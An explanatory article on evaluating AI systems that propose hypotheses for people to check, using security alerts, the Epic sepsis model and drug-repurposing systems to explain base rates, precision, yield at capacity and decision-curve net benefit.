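# How to evaluate AI systems that propose hypotheses for humans to investigate

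## What does it mean for an AI to propose and a human to investigate?

Some AI systems propose answers for people to check. The answer may be an alert about a possible attack on a computer network, a warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), an existing drug that might treat a different disease, or a suspected flaw in a program. Each of these is a *hypothesis*, even if its field calls it something else. An *investigation* is the work that establishes whether a hypothesis is true, such as an experiment, a blood test, or a forensic examination. There are usually more hypotheses than people can investigate, so somebody has to decide which to pursue and in what order. Hospitals and security teams call this *triage*.

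Evaluating an AI system that proposes hypotheses differs from marking exam answers because the results depend partly on the people who triage and investigate, and many hypotheses are never confirmed or refuted. Both difficulties appear when we follow a single hypothesis from proposal to outcome.

### An alert, a warning and a drug

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached an employee's computer at Capita, a British outsourcing company whose pensions arm keeps records for more than 600 organisations. Eight minutes later, the company's detection software, which was conventional security software and not a language model, raised an alert that identified the machine and carried the second most serious of four grades. The alert went to Capita's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems for attacks, which aimed to respond to alerts of that grade within an hour.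 The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, gives the rest of the timeline. Within four and a half hours, the attacker was using an administrator's account. The SOC took the machine off the network after 58 hours. A week after the break-in, the attacker began copying out the records of 6,656,037 people. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to a single device.

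*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes how alerts are usually handled in a university SOC, where the researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A "tier 1" analyst claims an alert, looks up the addresses and the log entries around it, and either closes it as harmless or escalates it to more experienced "tier 2" staff, who investigate it properly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further look. The log then records the analyst's opinion, which may never be checked against the facts.

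In a hospital, the proposer may be version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program built into the electronic patient record. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. The clinician triages the alert by looking at the patient and the chart, and if worried, orders blood cultures and other tests. Here the outcome normally reaches the record, but some cases can be missed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom neither the model nor the staff suspected would therefore count as a patient without sepsis.

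Drug candidates take more steps and more time to investigate. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system of cooperating AI agents that searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the thirty top-ranked candidates to test in the laboratory. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, inhibited three of four leukaemia cell lines at very low doses but affected a non-leukaemia line only at far higher doses.

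The binimetinib hypothesis remains unproven. An earlier clinical trial had found that the drug did little on its own for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment, but Co-Scientist's proposal concerned patients at the start of treatment. Tests on cells in a dish cannot settle whether the drug would help them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) limits the defensible claim to activity in particular cell lines under expert guidance. That round produced no results for the other twenty-five candidates.

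When an AI system analyses the data from testing its own proposal, its result can differ from a human's. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) built Robin, a system that proposes drugs, leaves the laboratory work to people and then analyses the data itself. Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for a common form of age-related blindness. Its analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in the retinal-cell activity being measured, while the human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase. Both showed an effect, but a reader who wants to know how good Robin's proposals are should probably use the human figure, since the other comes from the system that made the proposal.

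### What a check costs, and who pays for a miss

Triage of a security alert takes minutes, but investigating a successful attack can take weeks. Banstola and colleagues timed eight tickets, which took 9 to 18 minutes each by hand and 5 to 15 minutes with an AI agent that they had built themselves and so knew unusually well. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre, where the investigation after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average. Its nine-person security operations team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At nine minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take each member 400 hours of work per day, so such a team has to automate or ignore most of the alerts it receives.

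Checking a sepsis warning takes hours, and the patient's condition limits how long clinicians can spend on it. According to Tactical Medicine's *Prehospital Sepsis in 2026* (2026), the current international guideline says clinicians should give antibiotics within about an hour when sepsis is probable. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they may investigate first and treat within three hours. CHEST Physician reports that this relaxes an earlier instruction to treat within the first hour, so a check now has more chance to change the treatment.

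In drug research, a round of cell experiments takes weeks or months, and the animal studies and clinical trials that follow take years. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale laboratory validation of their system's ideas infeasible. The gap between proposing and testing is also widening, because, as Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, AI has made hypotheses easy to generate while testing them remains slow and different in every field.

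A false alarm mostly burdens whoever does the checking, although a patient may also get unnecessary antibiotics. A miss tends to harm someone else. Capita paid a £14 million fine, but the bank details, health information and criminal-record checks belonged to outsiders. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that some of them told the ICO of their anxiety and stress. A miss in a hospital harms the patient, while a miss in a laboratory harms future patients who will never hear of it. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Its molecular action was well understood by 2010, but a mass screen revealed its ability to protect hearing only about ten years later. They put the equivalent delay for a new use of ketamine at 22 years. Because nobody files a complaint about an untried drug, misses are much harder to count in science than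 in security.

### Counting the outcomes

Flagging a case or leaving it alone has four possible outcomes. A flagged case is a true positive if it turns out to be real and a false positive if it doesn't. An unflagged case is a false negative, or miss, if it is real and a true negative if it isn't.

Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area between August and October 2024. They did not show its scores to the staff, and they treated a score of 25 or more as an alert.

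| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 true positives | 3,832 false positives | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 false negatives | 27,070 true negatives | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The "no sepsis" figures follow from a rounded percentage in the study, so they may be off by fifteen or so patients. Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of true cases among all the cases the system looks at: 1,049 of 31,951, or 3.3%.
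- *Recall*, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system proposes: 650 of 1,049, or 62%.
- *Precision*, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of the system's hypotheses that are true: 650 of 4,482, or 14.5%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of cases with nothing to find that the system flags anyway: 3,832 of 30,902, or 12.4%.

People often confuse the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert with the share of alerts that are false. Only about one in eight patients without sepsis set off an alert, yet roughly six in seven alerts were false, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by almost thirty to one. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the system got right, is misleading here. The model was correct for about 87% of stays, while a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for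 about 97% and would have missed every patient with sepsis.

The numbers also depend on what counts as one hypothesis, so a precision figure means little without its unit. The table has one entry per hospital stay, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians see its alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, counting an alert as correct if sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

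It is also not always obvious what counts as a true positive. Yang and colleagues found that at least 27% of the alerts they studied came from real attacks that had failed, and that 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detected something suspicious that had a legitimate explanation. Whether a failed attack is a true positive depends on what the SOC wants to know. If only successful attacks count, the alerting rules had a precision of about 0.01%, which is also the base rate for whoever triages the alerts next. Four of the eleven successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts, and these misses can be counted only because the centre found the attacks by other means.

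### What people do with the hypothesis

Four habits of judgement affect what happens once a hypothesis reaches a person.

*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first answer a person sees, whether it is their own or the AI's. A biologist would be anchoring if they read Robin's 7.5-fold estimate and then settled on 5-fold when the data supported 1.75-fold.

*Automation bias* is accepting an automated system's answer, or its lack of an alert, with less checking than the system's reliability warrants. The agent that Banstola and colleagues tested reported an attack on a database and recommended isolating the machine. The request it had flagged was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. The agent changed its verdict after the analyst told it to look at the traffic; an analyst with automation bias would have accepted the original report.

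*Base-rate neglect* is judging how likely a hypothesis is without accounting for how rare true cases are. For example, a doctor may know that the sepsis model flags 62% of septic patients and only 12% of other patients. The doctor may well conclude that a flagged patient probably has sepsis, although the chance is about one in seven.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many, most of them unimportant. For example, a nurse who has answered two dozen false alarms may spend less time checking the next one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) uses the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift as one of its measures.

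### Why the AI's accuracy is not enough

Capita's alert would go into a table like the one above as a true positive. The detector raised it in eight minutes, so any evaluation of the detector alone would count the episode as a success. The failures came after the alert. The SOC often had only one analyst on shift, and for five months it had answered fewer than 30% of such alerts on time.

Limited staff capacity can greatly reduce the number of sepsis cases found, even when nobody makes a mistake. The sepsis model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across three hospitals, eight of them septic, out of thirteen or fourteen cases a day in all. If staff can examine only 20 flagged patients a day and take them as they come, they will reach about three septic patients. If tired clinicians then dismiss half of the real cases they see, they will catch only one or two a day, although the model's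 recall is still 62%.

A better AI can make this problem worse by giving humans more to investigate. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs of language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a recorded attack, and every design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Their own design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the others. That is an excellent trade-off for a security operations center with analysts to spare, but at Capita in 2023 the extra alerts would have joined a queue that was already going unanswered.

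Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, concludes that emergency departments should record, after deployment, who received each alert, what they did, how soon treatment began, and how many false alarms there were. Few studies do this. Of eleven in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, three measured how the alerts affected patients or their care. The effect of the human response is also hard to separate from other factors. In a large study of another sepsis system, fewer patients died when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates that result at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond fastest on well-staffed shifts and to the patients who are most obviously ill.

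## Why are most alerts false even when the system is accurate?

In the sepsis table, most alerts were false because patients without sepsis far outnumbered patients with it. The same happens wherever real cases are rare. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, gives the exact proportion of false alerts for any system. It requires only three quantities from that table: recall (*s*), the base rate (*b*) and the false positive rate (*f*).

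### Working out the precision of an alert

Suppose a system looks at N events. Of these, b × N are real and (1 − b) × N are harmless. The system flags a share s of the real ones, which makes s × b × N true alerts. It also flags a share f of the harmless ones, which makes f × (1 − b) × N false alerts. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

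If 20 of 10,000 events on a computer network are real attacks, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 18 of the attacks and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless events. So 18 of roughly 218 alerts are true, a precision of about 8%, even though the detector classifies 98% of events correctly.

Improving the detector helps much more in one direction than in the other:

| Change, per 10,000 events | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
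|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.18% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Real attacks become ten times as common | 180 | 196 | 48% |

Perfect recall adds two alerts and barely changes precision. For half the alerts to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.18%. The detector in the last row is unchanged, but its precision is higher because it watches a network that attackers hit more often. A phishing filter's precision also depends on how many phishing emails arrive.

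This calculation is often easier in odds. Before an alert, the odds that an event is an attack are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The detector is 45 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless event (90% against 2%), a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 45 to 499 for a flagged event, or about 1 to 11. An alert therefore raises the probability of an attack about fortyfold, from 0.2% to 8%, but most alerts are still false because attacks are so rare.

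Because attacks are rare, the detector is almost always right when it raises no alert. Only 2 of the roughly 9,780 events it doesn't flag are attacks, so it is right about 99.98% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 99.8% of all events are harmless.

### Axelsson's limit on intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a few dozen machines that together produce a million log records a day. He also assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records belonged to an intrusion.

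At that base rate, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, a rate that would be excellent for most medical tests, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, limits what such a system can do.

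He then compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known marks of particular attacks, came close to meeting the requirement. But the most ambitious of these tests used simulated traffic, and its detectors did much worse on previously unseen attacks.

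Axelsson acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. The result also depends on what counts as one event. An intruder who poses as an employee for a week leaves traces in far more than ten records, and the base rate is much higher for a detector that classifies the whole week at once than for one that classifies each record separately. But Axelsson's general prediction, that faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in intrusions, has held up well. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack.

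Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. As one response, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies under which staff wait for more evidence before they respond, since any single alert is probably false.

### The same formula in research

A scientific experiment can play the part of the detector. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a statistically significant result as an alert and asked how often it would be true. His symbols differ, but each has a counterpart above. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, so it is the base rate written as odds. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a real effect, which is its recall. The significance level α, usually 0.05, is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect,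 which is its false positive rate. The precision of a field's significant findings, or PPV (positive predictive value), is then:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Suppose one hypothesis is true for every hundred that are false, studies have a power of 0.8, and α is 0.05. Then 100 true hypotheses produce 80 significant results and 10,000 false ones produce 500, so 80 of the 580 significant results, or about 14%, are real. The probability is much lower in Ioannidis's example, where ten of 100,000 gene variants affect the risk of schizophrenia and a study has 60% power. A variant that just reaches significance in that study has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

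Ioannidis also added a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings because of flexible methods or selective reporting. With u at 0.10, the 14% falls to about 5%. Even without bias, the 14% falls to about 2% if ten teams test the same hypothesis and a single positive result counts as a discovery.

The formula also allows a less pessimistic conclusion, because researchers have some control over R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses they test. A team that tests only hypotheses with good prior evidence might test one true hypothesis for every four false ones, and then 80% of its significant findings would be true. An AI system that proposes hypotheses can also help raise R, because the precision of its proposals becomes the base rate for the experiments that follow.

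The other remedy is replication, which Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) work out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. With 80% power and α of 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. If the odds start at 1 to 100, one positive result raises them to 16 to 100, and a second from an independent repeat raises them to 256 to 100, a probability of 72%. The repeat has to be able to fail, and people have to report it if it does. In genetics, repeats often did fail. Of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. A repeat that shares the original's flaws, such as the same faulty assay, multiplies the odds by much less.

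Goodman and Greenland (2007), responding to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected but called the proof partly circular. They argued that the model treats every study as weak evidence, even a meta-analysis that pools many trials, so its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his estimates of the chance that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the kind of study, and that his equations work with any significance level.

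Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 with no bias raises the 14% to 62%, so strong results do deserve more credit than marginal ones. But if bias (u) is 0.10, no single study can get above 9%, however large and strict it is. The result therefore depends heavily on u, which is hard to measure, and on R. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics have found Ioannidis's assumptions about R too pessimistic.

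### Whether people make the correction

In 1978 Casscells and two colleagues gave 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard hospitals this problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every case, which the problem didn't specify. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

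Manrai and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 with much the same result. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 people gave the right answer, and Greenspun's *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (2015) reports that the most common answer was 95%, given by 27 of them. People who say 95% are giving the share of healthy people who test negative, but the question was about the share of people testing positive who are ill.

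To study why people ignore base rates, Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave variants of base-rate problems to about 1,500 people, most of whom were taking Hebrew University entrance exams and so had reason to try. In the best-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was green, and the court finds that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cab was green is 41%. The median answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability with the base rate left out, and only about one person in ten gave an answer near 41%.

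She proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and neglect all but the most relevant. The witness saw this particular cab, while the proportion of blue cabs in the city seems like background. To test this, she kept the numbers and changed the story. One of two pump motors had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and an instrument that is right four times in five indicated the other one. The base rate now described the motors themselves, and the median estimate of the probability that the instrument was right was 40%, almost exactly correct.

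That result is somewhat favorable to the account, because the medians for five stories of this kind ranged from 38% to 75%. The account still fits alerts fairly well, since "this patient may have sepsis" is about a particular patient, while "3% of patients here have sepsis" is about patients as a group. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* offers a rival explanation, that people add and average probabilities when Bayes' rule requires multiplying them.

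The share of alerts that are false is easier to work out from *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases such as "10 out of 100,000", than from percentages. In the figures that Tuttle and colleagues collected for Epic's sepsis model, 33 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 20 of them along with 120 patients who don't have it. The reader only has to compare the 20 correct alerts with the total of 140. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which about 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and about 24% with natural frequencies.

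That is a sixfold improvement, but three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of them had turned the counts back into probabilities, as school had taught them to, and then got stuck. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports success rates of 20% to 50% with natural frequencies, depending on the task. It also notes that training, diagrams and skill with numbers help people who work with percentages, so the format is only one factor.

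Psychologists disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that many supposed errors disappear once researchers distinguish the probability of a single case from a frequency over many cases. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and more so when they have learned them from experience. A commentary on his article, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the case persuasive but perhaps overstated.

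Koehler's point about experience seems the important one for alerts. A security analyst who closes false alerts all day has learnt the base rate from experience, and probably believes the next alert far less readily than the Harvard doctors believed their imaginary test. Somebody new to a system, or a doctor who sees one of its warnings a month, is closer to the Harvard doctors' position. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested radiologists on the output of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and base-rate neglect did not fully account for their errors. Rarity can also change how carefully people look, which is separate from how they reason about an alert.

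### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model raised alerts for 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis.

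The model had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians call this figure the *number needed to evaluate*, and it equals one divided by precision. Even this overstates the benefit, because staff had already treated most of the septic patients the model caught. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

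Rarity only partly explains the false alerts. The model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, so a septic patient was only about twice as likely as anyone else to trigger an alert. A likelihood ratio of two is weak evidence at any base rate. The model's *AUROC*, which does not depend on the base rate, was also poor. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At Michigan it was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and got 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that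 Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, with the alert threshold set separately at each so that recall was 60%. The new version did better than the original at all four, with a precision of 13% to 26% compared with 7% to 14%.

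| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model distinguished septic patients from others best at MetroHealth, where it wrongly flagged a third as many patients as in Oregon. But a larger share of its alerts were true in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model's error rates there had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been true. This is a thought experiment, because the patients who make sepsis common at a large referral hospital are also those whose sepsis is hardest to predict.

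Both studies include Michigan, where the old model caught 33% of septic patients and flagged 17% of the others. The new model caught 60% and also flagged 17% of the others. Precision rose only from 12% to 13% because the base rate was lower in the later study, so looking at precision alone would miss most of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

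The 2026 figures may still overstate the new model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would cut recall from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so some patients may have been counted as sepsis cases because of the alert. The sepsis rate did not change when the new model came in, which suggests that this effect was small.

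The number needed to evaluate was 4 to 8 when an alert counted as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the stay. It was 21 to 35 when sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 when it had to follow within four hours. Precision also varies among other alerting systems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments.

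Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low because silencing adds no information about who is ill. They suggest having a nurse screen flagged patients at the bedside, which would add information. At MetroHealth, a flagged patient has odds of about 1 to 4 of having sepsis. If the nurse's screen were positive four times as often in septic patients as in others, a flagged patient who also screened positive would have even odds.

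## How much is a list of hypotheses worth when only some can be investigated?

Whether people should investigate a system's alerts depends on what share of them are true, what a true alert is worth, how much time and money a check takes, and how many checks people can make.

### The rule for a single hypothesis

A hypothesis is worth investigating when its probability of being true, multiplied by its value if true, exceeds the cost of checking it. If a test costs £100 and the hypothesis would be worth £2,000 if true, it is worth testing when its probability is above 5%, which is the cost divided by the value.

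Doctors can reach such a figure without putting a price on anything. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a *threshold probability* of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

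The rule can require far more checking than people can do. Only about one alert in 10,000 at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied came from a successful attack, so at nine minutes per alert, analysts would spend about 1,500 hours to find each one. If an hour costs £40, that is £60,000, far less than Capita's £14 million fine. If attacks on the centre did anything like that much damage, every alert would be worth checking, but the centre's nine-person team could never get through them all.

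When time is the limit, checking one hypothesis means not checking another. People should then rank hypotheses by expected value per hour of checking and work down the list until the hours run out. Many hypotheses that would be worth checking on their own will never be checked.

Producing more hypotheses barely helps when checking them costs far more than generating them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI-driven discovery, calculates how many hypotheses can be checked by dividing a fixed budget by the combined cost of generating and verifying one. If verifying a hypothesis costs 100 times as much as generating it, making generation free allows only 1% more checks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that physical testing will remain expensive as the cost of generating ideas approaches zero, so the backlog will move to laboratory testing.

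### Two systems and twenty checks

Suppose people can check only 20 hypotheses. System A offers 100 in no particular order, and 30 of them are true. System B offers 400 in ranked order, and 40 of them are true, including 12 of the top 20.

A's precision is 30% and B's is 10%, but checking the top 20 hypotheses on each list confirms, on average, only 6 of A's and 12 of B's. This count is the *yield at capacity*, the number of hypotheses confirmed when people can investigate only a fixed number. Dividing it by the number of checks gives *precision at k*, where k is the number of hypotheses people check from the top of the list. At k = 20, it is 60% for B and 30% for A, whose top 20 are no better than the rest of its list. B leads only because of its ranking, since 20 random picks from its list would confirm only 2 on average.

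B's lead also depends on the number 20. If its other 28 true hypotheses are scattered evenly through the remaining 380, the comparison changes with capacity:

| Checks people can make | Confirmed from A | Confirmed from B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 14 |
| 100 | 30 | 18 |
| 400 | 30 | 40 |

An evaluator who doesn't know how many checks the eventual users can run should therefore report the yield for several numbers of checks. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a benchmark for models that predict which crystals are stable, similarly goes down each model's ranked list and calculates precision and recall after every crystal.

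Drug researchers use a related measure, the *enrichment factor*, for *virtual screening*, in which software scores a library of molecules and chemists test the best-scoring ones. It is the hit rate among the selected molecules divided by the hit rate in the whole library. B's enrichment factor is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. It would reach its maximum of 10 if all of the top 20 were true.

The enrichment factor works well for comparing two rankings of the same list but poorly for comparing different lists. If B's developers added 400 worthless hypotheses to the bottom of its list, its enrichment factor would double to 12, but people would still confirm the same 12 hypotheses.

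Readers should also check definitions, because the same name can refer to different measures. *Matbench Discovery* defines the discovery acceleration factor as precision divided by the base rate. *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022) uses the same name for a comparison of how many tests a method and a random search need to find a given number of good materials. The 2022 paper also defines "discovery yield" as the share of all good materials that a method finds, which for B would be 12 out of 40, or 30%.

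All these figures are uncertain when people have checked only a few hypotheses. If 12 of 20 turn out to be true, the system's long-run success rate in its top 20 could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Drug researchers tested 1,521 molecules from a screen of 1.7 billion against β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that hit rates in smaller samples from the 1,521 became stable only when the samples reached several hundred molecules. An earlier screen against the same enzyme had tested just 44, and such screens typically test a few dozen.

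### Charging for the reading

The *cost per confirmed hypothesis* is the total cost divided by the number of hypotheses confirmed. The total should include the time people spend reading proposals. At five minutes each, B's 400 proposals take about 33 hours to read and A's 100 take about 8.

If each check takes an eight-hour day, reading time matters little. Counting both reading and checking, each confirmed hypothesis takes about 28 hours with A and 16 with B. But if a check takes half an hour, each confirmed hypothesis takes about 3.1 hours with A and 3.6 with B, so A is more efficient even though it yields half as many.

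People could avoid most of this reading time by reading only B's top 20, which takes 100 minutes and cuts the time per confirmed hypothesis to about an hour. But they save that time only if they trust the ranking enough to leave the other 380 proposals unread, 28 of which are true.

### Net benefit

Yield at capacity ignores the harm that false hypotheses do, such as an unnecessary biopsy or a course of antibiotics for a patient who didn't need it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that subtracts this harm:

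net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which a person would act. For a doctor who would act at 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive.

Suppose A and B both searched the same 1,000 candidates, and the people would act at 10%. Net benefit per 1,000 candidates is then:

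| | True | False | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all 100 checked | 30 | 70 | 22.2 |
| B, all 400 checked | 40 | 360 | 0 |
| A, 20 checked | 6 | 14 | 4.4 |
| B, 20 checked | 12 | 8 | 11.1 |

B's full list is worth nothing here, because its precision of 10% equals the threshold. Checking the whole list would find 40 true hypotheses, but the loss from checking the false ones would exactly offset their value. With 20 checks, B is worth two and a half times as much as A.

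The same arithmetic applies to the sepsis alerts that Tuttle and colleagues counted. At a threshold of 10%, the 650 true alerts and 3,832 false ones give a net benefit of about 7 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to finding seven septic patients with no false alarms. Treating every patient as a suspected case would give about −75 at the same threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the alerts' net benefit is −10, so a hospital with that threshold would do better to switch them off. The alerts break even at a threshold of 14.5%, which is their precision.

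People disagree about thresholds, so Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit over a range of them, which gives a *decision curve*. The plot also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. In the prostate example that Vickers and colleagues use, a prediction model has a higher net benefit than either unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. They consider thresholds that low implausible for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, though perhaps reasonable for a skin biopsy.

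A good ranking may not be enough if the predicted probabilities are wrong. If a model's developers divided all its predicted risks by ten, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy. Such an error wouldn't affect a team that was going to check exactly 20 hypotheses from B's list, since the top 20 would be unchanged. It would matter if the team had to decide whether the twentieth hypothesis was worth checking at all. The measure in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) covers that decision too. At each budget, it penalises a system both for false discoveries and for holding back too many candidates.

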